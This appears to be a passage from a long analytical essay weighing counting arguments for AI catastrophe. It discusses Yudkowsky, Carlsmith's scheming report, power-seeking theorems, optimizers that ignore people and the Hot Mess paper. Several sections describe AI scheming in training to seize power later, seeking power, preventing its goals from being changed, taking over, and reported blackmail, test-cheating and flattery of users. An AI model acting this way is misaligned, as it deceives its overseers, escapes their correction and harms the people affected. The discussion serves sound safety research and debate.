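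On the second premise, Yudkowsky is right that "good" and "bad" are a poor way to divide up outcomes. He makes the same complaint about someone who counts one good outcome and two bad ones and arrives at 33%. Such divisions reflect how easily people can put an outcome into words. But this doesn't show that we should divide outcomes by arrangements of molecules instead, because no known process picks the future at random from all possible arrangements of the solar system.

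The third premise is true, but a forecaster who spread probability evenly over all arrangements of the solar system's matter would expect something like a cloud of gas. Nearly all of those arrangements contain no computers either, so the even spread also makes it almost certain that there will be no AI. It nearly rules out paperclips and tiny spirals too, although Yudkowsky mentioned both as things that might fill the future.

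The count also ignores how matter is arranged now, so it would imply that humanity will be gone by next Tuesday. A new pack of cards comes sorted, in just one of about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and stays sorted until somebody shuffles it. Yudkowsky therefore has to show that advanced AI would rearrange matter the way shuffling rearranges cards.

Novelty alone wouldn't make all possible futures equally likely. The first nuclear reactor had no precedent, yet the next day almost every atom on Earth was where a physicist would have expected it. The argument that most possible futures contain no humans could at most show that r, the probability of catastrophe if precedent fails, is close to 1. It gives no value for w, the probability that precedent fails. If w is 5% and precedent suggests almost no risk, the total probability of catastrophe is only about 5%, even with r close to 1.

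### From arrangements to goals

Yudkowsky told Patel that the molecular version was there to illustrate a point. When Patel objected that nobody should treat all arrangements of atoms as equally likely, Yudkowsky instead treated as equally likely all the computations over arrangements of the solar system that something might maximise. Each computation is a rule that gives every arrangement a score, such as the number of paperclips in it. The AI looks for the arrangement with the highest score and tries to bring it about.

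This version of the argument is much better. An AI with a goal would arrange matter in a particular way rather than at random, so the forecaster needs a probability distribution over goals instead of over arrangements. This version also explains why catastrophe isn't likely next Tuesday, since no machine yet has the power to rearrange the solar system.

But there are infinitely many scoring rules, and they can't all be equally likely, because any equal positive probabilities would add up to more than 1. The forecaster has to give some rules more weight than others, which again means choosing a base measure. The new version also assumes that AI will become powerful enough to override people, that it will push hard towards whatever scores highest, and that its goal could be almost anything. None of these assumptions follows from ignorance. Yudkowsky adds that the "super vast majority" of goals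 are incompatible with human existence, a claim that depends on what a powerful optimizer would do to people its goal leaves out.

The number of bad goals would matter less if developers could reliably find good ones. *Counting Arguments and AI* makes this point about evolution, where the number of possible organisms is unimportant as long as small improvements can lead to fitter ones. A lock with six dials has a million combinations, but a thief who hears a click when each dial is right needs at most 60 tries. Whether developers get similar feedback about an AI's goals depends on how training works.

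Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He imagines an alien who has watched 10,000 planets build AI and so knows the range of goals that a given training method produces. He told Patel that we should definitely use the alien's record if we had it. He spreads probability evenly because we lack that record, so the better people understand training, the less they need to do the same.

### Patel's objections

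Patel thought we should expect the world to stay as it is unless we have very good reasons to think otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that what Patel calls normal is a tiny flash in a universe 13.8 billion years old. Even on Earth, a great deal has changed in the last 20,000 years.

Patel said that this "proves too much", because a theologian who expected the rapture could also point to how wild human history has been. Yudkowsky answered that the rapture would violate the laws of physics. Patel then gave an example that wouldn't, in which someone is 99% sure that tiny self-copying machines will turn the whole world into goo, because things that copy themselves come to outnumber things that don't. Yudkowsky said that life had already done something like that.

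He then described two great changes in the history of the universe. At first it contained only things that lasted because they were stable. The first change came when a molecule arose that could copy itself. The second comes when intelligent things begin to design other intelligent things, and in the long run it would transform everything people call normal, even the leaves on the trees. Patel seemed to find this plausible. Yudkowsky pointed out that the scepticism Patel had used against the rapture would also rule out this second change, so it disproved too much. Patel called that "a really good point", but said it left open how and when the change would happen.

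Patel accepted only that the distant future will look nothing like the present, and people could still be living in it. Most features of Stone Age life have disappeared over the last 20,000 years, but humans have survived, although we could only have observed a history in which they did. Assuming that things will stay as they are works well for next week and badly for the next million years. Forecasts about AI mostly concern the decades in between, where a forecaster needs to know what could cause or prevent change.

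Yudkowsky says something similar elsewhere in the interview. When Patel proposed starting from the world as we see it today, Yudkowsky joked that on this view the calendar would never reach 2024. Patel replied that we have very strong reasons to expect the year to change. Yudkowsky advised looking at the processes that produce change instead of the grand view, which he said never gives the right answer. That advice also applies to counting all possible futures, which is an extremely grand view.

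Patel also objected that we know something about how developers make these systems, including what data they use and what they reward in training. Yudkowsky replied that humans "came out pretty different" from what evolution selected them for. If he is right, we can't infer the resulting goals from the training method alone. Knowing the method could still narrow the range of likely goals. Yudkowsky allowed that training on human text makes a good result more likely than training on something with no connection to people, but he thought the chance remained close to zero.

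Patel was most dissatisfied that the theory predicted the end of humanity and almost nothing before it. He compared Yudkowsky to an economist who is sure that civilisation will collapse within ten years but can't offer any earlier forecast that could be checked. Yudkowsky answered that an end point can be easier to predict than the path to it. Someone who plays Go against the program AlphaGo can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

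That is true of AlphaGo, but we know it will win because we know its goal and have seen it beat strong players. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI taking over the world. Yudkowsky also argued that he makes no bold predictions and only refutes narrow theories, leaving "the maximum entropy state of doom". This describes a lottery well, because the possible outcomes are settled in advance. With AI, people who reject the same narrow theories can still disagree about which possible outcomes are left.

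### Errors in the model of a rocket

Patel asked whether Yudkowsky's estimate, which rounded to a 0% chance of survival, allowed for errors in his own model. Yudkowsky said that his model no doubt had many errors, but they were unlikely to be the helpful kind. When engineers model a rocket poorly, the rocket doesn't usually fly twice as far on half the fuel and land more precisely than they calculated. This argument is separate from the count of possible futures. If it is right, uncertainty about the model doesn't favour good and bad outcomes equally, which the symmetry argument requires it to do.

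Real spacecraft support his point. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* recounts how NASA lost the Viking 1 lander in 1982, after six years on Mars. Engineers sent a software update to protect its ageing battery, and the update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, because the error had cut the link they needed to correct it. The Mars Observer probe lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Its builders knew the relevant physics and had experience of earlier probes, but nobody had flown that probe on that mission before.

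In such projects only a few outcomes count as success, and nobody can retrieve the machine for repairs. To see how errors affect the chance of success, suppose a probe has to land within 1 km of a point on a line, and its landing place follows a bell curve centred on the calculated one. The table gives the chance of success for different standard deviations of the error.

| Calculated landing place | Error 0.5 km | Error 1 km | Error 3 km | Error 10 km |
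|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the target | 95% | 68% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 km from the target | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% | 7.6% |

If an engineer calculates that the probe will hit the target, larger errors can only lower its chance of doing so. An optimistic developer with a plan for safe AI is in this position, and Yudkowsky's remark is right about that case. But Yudkowsky himself is like an engineer who calculates that the probe will miss. That engineer should become more hopeful on learning that the calculation is unreliable, because an error might make the probe hit. Even so, the chance of success never gets much above 16%, however large the error, and a smaller target would lower that limit.

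The size of the target and the number of ways to reach it therefore both matter a great deal. If safety depends on ten independent things all going right, each with a 10% chance, the probability of success is one in 10 billion. If any one of the ten is enough, the probability is 65%. Patel suggested having "multiple shots on goal", and Yudkowsky replied that different approaches to making AI safe don't have independent chances of working. Otherwise, he said, we could ask GPT-4 for 10,000 ideas and one of them would be bound to work. He is right that a long list of bad ideas doesn't help, but ideas can be partly independent, and a few reasonable ones would still improve the odds.

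Some parts of AI development also tolerate errors that would destroy a rocket. Developers can double the training data and usually get a system that works at least as well, whereas a rocket with fuel tanks twice the size might never leave the ground. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was comparing the rocket to an AI's goals, not its abilities. Whether the comparison holds then depends on how exact the goals have to be. In the Bankless transcript, he says that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us, which makes it sound as if the goals could be fairly inexact. But he thinks getting an AI to care a little is as hard as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11.

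Another difficulty with the analogy is that an engineer's model of a rocket is a plan for making it work, while Yudkowsky's model is a forecast that other people's plans will fail. Such a forecast can easily be too pessimistic. Someone assessing an early spacecraft might have predicted that the heat of re-entry would destroy it because they hadn't thought of heat-resistant tiles. The spacecraft would then have done better than forecast without any luck, because its builders solved a problem the forecaster had thought hopeless.

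Builders are more likely to find such solutions if they can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of blurring two claims. One is that people have to succeed on the first critical try, meaning the first time failure would be fatal. The other is that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. Christiano expects them to learn a lot. The essay answers that tests never reproduce the real conditions exactly, as the builders of the Mars Observer discovered. Still, they got the spacecraft almost to Mars, which they could hardly have done without earlier missions and tests.

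Pessimists have to use judgement in deciding how much to allow for error. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* distinguishes projects that succeed by default, such as flights on modern airliners, from those that fail by default, such as a new computer program on its first run. Fixing one bug in such a program often leaves another that will crash it anyway. The post puts AI in the second group and argues that almost all technical surprises would be bad. But it also describes how someone whose model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe might lower that to 90%, because governments could act sooner or researchers could make progress faster than expected. Commenters objected that nobody can know AI will fail by default without a model of what AI will be like, and that the two sides disagree about those very models. The post's author agreed that putting AI in the second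 group needs its own justification.

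## What a goal-directed optimizer does to people its goal leaves out

Pessimists who think AI will fail by default usually have optimizers in mind. An undirected change, such as a shift in the climate, may help people or harm them, but an optimizer keeps changing the world until no available action would raise its score. Suppose developers build a very powerful optimizer whose goal doesn't mention people. If it can raise its score by using land, energy or atoms that people need, it will take them, even though its goal isn't hostile to people.

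If an optimizer's goal leaves people out, that is a reason to expect harm rather than benefit, so good and bad outcomes are not symmetric. But an optimizer whose goal was human flourishing would push equally hard towards that. How likely developers are to succeed in giving an optimizer such a goal is a separate question.

### Dividing one unit of resources

Suppose an AI controls one unit of resources and splits it between human needs, h, and some other use, s, so that h + s = 1. If the AI's score is s, it maximizes the score by setting s to 1 and h to 0. It does the same if the score gives human needs a little weight, as in s + 0.01h, because resources add 100 times as much to the score when spent on s as when spent on h, however little people have left.

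Now suppose the score is ln s + 0.01 ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm. A logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens out, so the first scraps for people add a lot to the score and the last additions to s add very little. The best split is the one at which a little more of either would add the same amount:

1/s = 0.01/h.

This gives h = 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. Square roots also flatten out, but less sharply, and they leave people with much less.

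| Score | Share left for people |
|---|---|
| s | 0 |
| s + 0.01h | 0 |
| √s + 0.01√h | 0.01% |
| ln s + 0.01 ln h | 1% |

The last three goals all give people a weight of 0.01 and differ only in shape. With the logarithmic goal, people always get something, because ln h falls without limit as h approaches zero. With a goal like s + 0.01h, they get nothing unless their weight is larger than the weight on s. If a goal of this kind covered a thousand possible uses for the resources, people would need the largest weight of all to get anything. Yudkowsky's remark that an AI would have to care about us only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare us is therefore true of only some goals.

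Whether keeping 1% would be a catastrophe depends partly on what it is 1% of. One percent of the world's farmland would feed about 80 million people at today's yields, and billions would starve. If people kept 1% of the Sun's output, they would have about 22 million times the energy that reaches the Earth, and everyone could live in luxury. They would still have no say in the split. If that lasted for ever, it would count as a permanent loss of control and so as a catastrophe, though most people would much prefer it to extinction.

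Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* argues that a superintelligence would not leave the Earth its sunlight just because the Earth receives only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. It points out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion but won't send you $77.18, which is the same fraction of his wealth. An AI that cared nothing for people would not give up even that small a fraction for them. But a little care could be enough, depending on the shape of the AI's goal. With the logarithmic goal, a weight of about one in two billion would leave the Earth its sunlight, and with square roots the weight would have to be about one in 47,000. These figures ignore any danger that people might pose to the AI, for instance by building a rival, so sparing them could require a larger weight.

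### Goals that omit something

People care about so many things that anyone who writes down a goal for a machine will probably leave some of them out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes when this is harmful. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only some of those features, and the robot maximizes its score on that goal.

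Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and they want to maximize the total of the four scores. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Wellbeing is very hard to measure, so the designers give the system a goal that includes only revenue and engagement.

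Suppose the four scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and that none can fall below zero. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. The designers would be pleased so far, but the system continues until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the person's total welfare must eventually fall below any level we choose. The conditions are roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted feature can fall far enough to do serious damage. The result holds whichever features the person mentions and whatever method the robot uses.

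The theorem assumes that the robot optimizes its goal as far as possible and that nobody ever changes the goal. It doesn't show that human survival is among the omitted features. A recommendation system could ruin a community without killing anyone. Extinction would follow only if human lives competed with the goal for resources and the AI controlled those resources.

A goal can also go wrong by including slightly too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that should earn a reward of M for reaching its final goal. The designer mistakenly also gives it M/20 for each step it spends in a state that is only useful for getting there. Each visit to the final goal commits the agent to a very long wait in an ordinary state. If the wait is 100 steps, pursuing the final goal earns about M/100 per step, while staying in the useful state earns M/20 per step, so the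 agent stays there forever.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. The robot could hold every omitted feature at its starting level, so that any rise in its score would be a real gain for the person. This is hard because nobody has a full list of the features. Alternatively, the person could keep changing the goal, each time choosing the features that matter most at the time. They prove that this produces steady improvement as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot might waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. The person must also remain able to change the goal, and a capable AI might have a reason to prevent that.

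### Power as a means to most goals

Some things are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to calculate digits of π would both do better if they had more energy and nobody switched them off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others infer that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek survival and resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If this is right, we could predict dangerous behaviour without knowing an AI's goal.

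Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple case, an agent can shut itself down now or stay on and later choose among three other end states. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, shutdown ranks first in a quarter of them, so staying on is better in the other three quarters. With 99 other states, staying on is better in 99% of rankings. They proved similar results for agents that move step by step through a finite set of states. For most reward functions (rules that score each state), the best behaviour tends to keep the agent's options open.

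The figure depends on how we count the states. If we count the three states that follow staying on as one, shutdown ranks first half the time. The rule also has exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to more power than another, 3/4 against 2/3 on the paper's measure, but is less likely to be the best action.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one outcome to another. But Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes the prediction conditional for trained systems: they will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward function used in training. A system could earn high reward in training through habits that happened to work there,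 and the theorems would then be of little use for predicting what it does elsewhere.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds a weaker tendency. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we draw at random, with no bias towards any outcome. In any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Unlike many earlier models, Gallow's lets Sia care about both the outcome and how it gets there. If Sia most wants to calculate digits of π, for instance, it might not want to stop calculating to turn people into computers.

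Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to leave less to chance, to keep its own desires and to choose actions that allow more choices later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose a game offers Sia one of five prizes each day and ends when Sia takes one. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia likes it more than the other four, so Sia will probably wait. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards keeping desires and argues that an agent can rationally pursue a goal without preserving it.

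An agent can be biased towards having more choices without wanting to survive. Gallow describes an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so a randomly chosen plan probably would too. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

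Gallow's strongest point is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most people could do more of what they want if they had a billion dollars, but few try to get it, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI that wanted only to bring someone milk as soon as possible would waste time by first taking over the dairy industry. Someone might reply that a superintelligence could take over with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants, so this reply assumes something about desires that are supposed to be unknown.

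In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of the original idea. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including those it can only make more likely. If one position extends that range in every direction, an agent that maximizes its expected score will choose it whatever its goal, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. Money or computing power might come close to extending the range this way.

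Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict every choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest will take the first option, because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will take the second, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Without knowing what the agent wants, we can't say which option gives it more power.

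This problem nearly disappears when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. Tarsney thinks that nearly every maximizing agent would be tempted by such a chance unless its prospects were already excellent or it would lose a great deal by trying. So the theory predicts most about the AIs that would be most dangerous, and much less about AIs in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get very much of it.

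Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that AI is harmless. In a two-way choice between killing everyone and leaving them alone, an AI with Gallow's random desires would prefer killing half the time. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. But neither argues that real AIs will have random goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also objects that real agents have several goals and often refuse to pursue one at the expense of all the others. To predict catastrophe, one must show both that power would be useful to an AI and that the AI would care so little about the consequences that it would disempower humanity to get it. This matters in the resource example, where maximizing √s + 0.01√h or ln s + 0.01 ln h leaves people something, while maximizing s + 0.01h leaves them nothing.

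### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI smarter than people would consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end, and that humanity would almost certainly die in the process. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a short page in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that AI killing everyone is "overwhelmingly more likely" than AI keeping people alive. They don't claim complete certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a doctor might just manage to save the friend's life.

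They argue that training gives an AI preferences nobody can predict, that these almost never match human ones, and that a sufficiently powerful AI will act on them. They add that developers have to get this right on the first critical try, because a superintelligence that tried to kill us would succeed.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book offers parables instead of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, whose critics have told them that their work will destroy the world. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about superintelligence but no testable ones about present systems. The book's online appendix does list cases of AI systems blackmailing people, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these failings are rare and resemble human ones, so they are poor evidence of alien preferences.

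That answer helps less than it seems to. One reader of the essay pointed out that a ruler with human motives and unlimited power could also neglect or kill everyone else. In the resource example, people lose everything whenever the score gives them too little weight, whether the AI uses the resources for paperclips or for its own glory.

Barnett and colleagues have a better reply to the claim that most goals which make an AI act nicely would still be deadly. Many motives could explain why a coworker brings cookies to the office, including a plot to poison everyone. Nobody concludes that the coworker is probably a murderer, because we learn little about how common each motive is by counting the possibilities. But we also have long experience of what people do when they could easily harm us. The AI systems we have seen behave nicely could not take over the world if they tried.

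They also doubt that there will be a sharp line between AIs too weak to kill everyone and AIs that could. Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. In the story, the mature dragons exchange a nod and roast their owners, whether they grew up quickly or slowly.

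A middle stage would help if an AI with some power behaved much as it would with more. It would help less if the AI was waiting for a better opportunity. Microsoft is a reassuring example partly because it needs employees, customers and courts, but an AI that could run factories by itself might not need any of them. Neither side shows how closely an AI's behaviour at the middle stage would match its later behaviour, and a close match would make the first critical try much less frightening.

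A catastrophe of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires five conditions. The AI's goal gives people too little weight or none, more resources keep improving its score, it becomes powerful enough to take what people need, no rule stops it, and no rival stops it. If these conditions were independent and each were 90% likely, the chance of all five holding would be 59%. They are probably not independent, because a very powerful AI could get around both rules and rivals. If they always held or failed together, the chance would be 90%. Someone who is nearly certain of this catastrophe therefore has to be nearly certain of each condition.

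### Limited goals, rules and rival AIs

A common argument holds that any useful AI will end up as an unlimited optimizer. An agent with inconsistent preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it with fewer resources, so a capable AI should avoid this by maximizing the expected value of some score. *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem proves capable agents must maximize expected value. *Decision theory doesn’t prove that useful strong AIs will* also disputes the step from useful to dangerous AI. It suggests developers could build useful AIs that don't try to reshape the whole long-run future, which might make the early stages of rapid AI progress safer.

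The score an AI maximizes may have an upper limit. Suppose the AI only wants to complete one task, and using resources s gives it a 1 − e^(−10s) chance of success. If it cares about nothing else, it still takes the whole unit, because each extra bit of resources makes success slightly more certain. A limit on the goal is therefore not enough to protect people. But if the score also includes 0.01h, where h is what people are left with, the AI stops when s reaches about 0.69. Its chance of success is then 99.9%, and about 31% of the resources are left for people. When the score was s + 0.01h, the same small amount of care left them nothing.

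A rule could protect people even from an AI that didn't care about them. If an AI valued only s but could never let h fall below 0.2, people would keep 20% of the resources. But developers would have to define h correctly, or the AI might meet the rule by storing food that nobody could reach. The rule would also have to bind any AIs that the first one built.

Several AIs might check one another, as governments and companies do now. Tarsney points out that power need not come at anyone's expense. If friends ordering pizza would all go along with whatever any one of them suggested, each would have complete control over the toppings. But agents that want different things and won't give way have to compete, and competition can stop any one of them from taking everything.

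Competition among AIs helps people only if some of the power is on their side. If ten AIs each controlled a tenth of the resources and one of them served people, people might keep 10%. If none did, the ten could divide the world among themselves and leave people with as little as a single AI would, like the dragons in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. People might still be able to bargain if they had something to trade or could threaten to do damage.

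### How consistently AI systems pursue goals

These arguments assume that an AI pursues its goal steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether current systems fail in that way or simply make a mess. They divided error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the consistent part of a system's error, and variance measures how much its answers vary between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 0. A system that answers 2 every time has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, while one that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both are equally inaccurate, but only the first behaves like a machine pursuing the wrong target. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

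The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were also more inconsistent, although accuracy was similar. This suggests that the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern.

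Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less so, on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as these models got larger, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

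A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is a poor guide to danger. A model that almost never made mistakes would count as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were random, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. A reply on the paper's behalf agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* adds that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion.

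Hägele and colleagues also make a counting argument. Among all systems that change over time, those that optimize a fixed goal have "measure zero", meaning they are a vanishingly small share. The paper therefore concludes that AIs probably won't become optimizers without considerable effort. The forum post, drawing on a reply from Claude Opus 4.5, counters that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare. Developers produced those anyway, because training doesn't pick systems at random. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky when he counts arrangements of matter.

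Developers are working hard to build systems that can keep working towards a goal. Cotra's software forecasts proved too low in early 2026 because models were soon finishing much longer tasks than before. A model is unlikely to finish a task that would take a person many hours unless it notices and corrects many of its own mistakes. Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results may understate how steadily newer models work. Still, finishing an assigned task is different from pursuing a goal of one's own for years.

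Inconsistency wouldn't make a powerful AI safe. People are inconsistent too, and they have still taken over the habitats of many other species. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that if developers trained a model on the wrong objective, its random errors would shrink as it became more capable, and it would pursue that objective more reliably.

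## Whether an AI's goals can be treated as a random draw

An optimizer whose goal gives no weight to people is dangerous, so a forecaster needs to know how often training would produce one. Developers choose what an AI learns from and which behaviour to reward, but they don't write its goals. Modern AI systems are neural networks, mathematical functions with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random parameters and uses a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to change them a little at a time to improve the system's score. The score depends on what the system does, not why it does it. If the only round gold objects in training are coins, an AI that pursues round gold objects scores as well as one that pursues gold coins.

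Some people infer from this that a trained AI probably has a bad goal. Their counting argument runs:

1. Many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training.
2. Few of those goals are good for humans.
3. So an AI that behaved well in training probably has a bad goal.

This is better than counting every possible goal, because it leaves out the goals that training would have removed. But the conclusion follows only if training is about equally likely to produce each of the remaining goals, or at least doesn't strongly favour the good ones.

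### Carlsmith's two versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether an AI might perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, which he calls scheming. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and understands that developers will change it if it behaves badly, behaving well may be the best way to get more paperclips. The same plan would suit an AI that wanted staples or happiness. An AI that behaves well without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as getting gold coins during the task or a high score. So of the goals that would lead an AI to perform well in training, more belong to schemers than to non-schemers.

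According to the strict counting argument, SGD will probably produce a schemer unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The hazy version supports only giving scheming substantial weight, because it could come about in many ways and nobody has shown that training would avoid them.

Carlsmith relies on the hazy version, although he calls it unprincipled. He doubts the strict one because training may favour one kind of AI as a whole. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one and no others, and we want to guess where Bob ate. Counting restaurants makes Chinese food 91% likely, while counting cuisines makes it 50% likely. If Bob loves Mexican food, both figures are too high. Carlsmith still thinks the number of goals matters somewhat. For example, he gives no significant weight to the possibility that an AI behaves well in training because it wants the staff who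 built it to get pay rises, since so few goals would lead to it.

A formula shows what the strict version leaves out:

odds of a bad goal = (number of bad goals / number of good goals) × (average weight of a bad goal / average weight of a good goal).

The odds that training produces a dangerous goal rather than a safe one equal the ratio of dangerous goals to safe goals, multiplied by the ratio of the average probabilities that training lands on a goal of each kind. Counting goals gives only the first ratio, and the strict argument assumes that the second is 1.

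Carlsmith gives an example in which the second ratio could matter more. Suppose schemers' goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10³⁰ to 1. If each step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps of selection against schemers would cancel their numerical advantage. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps. But a step can select against schemers only if they score worse, and a perfect schemer behaves exactly like an honest AI.

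He thinks schemers would probably score slightly worse, because they have to work out that they should play along and keep checking for a chance to escape. In his toy calculation, a network can perform 10,000 steps of reasoning in a row, and a schemer uses ten of them, or 0.1%, to decide to play along. But a schemer can have a simpler goal, which takes fewer parameters to store. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to store 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, doing without one of them frees at most 0.0001% of its parameters. The first percentage is at least a thousand times the second, but the first is a share of computing time and the second is a share of memory, and the calculation doesn't show how much each would affect the score.

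Carlsmith estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in an AI that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own training, and has learned long, varied, real-world tasks by standard methods. The probability of catastrophe could be lower, since a schemer might never get a chance to act.

### The parallel with memorising

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that a similar argument leads to the false conclusion that SGD should produce networks that overfit, meaning they fail on examples they haven't seen. A network that has only memorised its training examples can do anything on new ones, while a network that generalises has to get them right, so far more functions memorise than generalise.

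Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, and the network was trained on only 992 of the problems. A function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 would get about 5,000 of the other problems right, or one in 20,000. The share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right is so small that the program Belrose and Pope used to calculate it returned zero. Yet the networks do learn to solve addition problems that weren't in their training data.

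By the same count, larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalise better, and never worse, if engineers adjust the training settings to the width.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one task where chance was 50%, ordinary training with SGD produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though networks with similar parameters got less than 53%.

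In the addition example, bad functions outnumber good ones by a factor with more than 100 million digits, but training favoured the good functions by an even larger factor. Training can therefore overcome an enormous numerical advantage, so the strict counting argument fails as a general rule. The example doesn't show how training weights goals. Belrose and Pope think the hazy version of the argument fails too, because a hazy argument for overfitting persuaded many researchers for years and turned out to be wrong.

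### Whether goals are basic enough to count

A defender of the counting argument could reply that goals are different from functions. Huemer allows probability to be spread evenly only over the possibilities that explain the others, and an AI's goal might explain its behaviour. An even spread would then be reasonable for goals even though it fails for functions. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they argue that the counting argument would fail even on his view.

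Belrose and Pope call the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour "goal realism". A goal realist might picture a slot that holds the goal and separate machinery that would pursue any goal placed in it. Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism". In their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. They doubt that training would produce a slot, because machinery that can pursue any goal has to store a lot of information that is useless for its current goal. Networks usually do better when they learn a task as a whole.

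Even a system with an explicit goal might not pursue it in the way people fear. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many operation plans, estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. They expect the planner to exploit flaws in the estimates, for instance by telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail administrators, however many plans it considers. Patients would still go untreated, but that would be less frightening than scheming.

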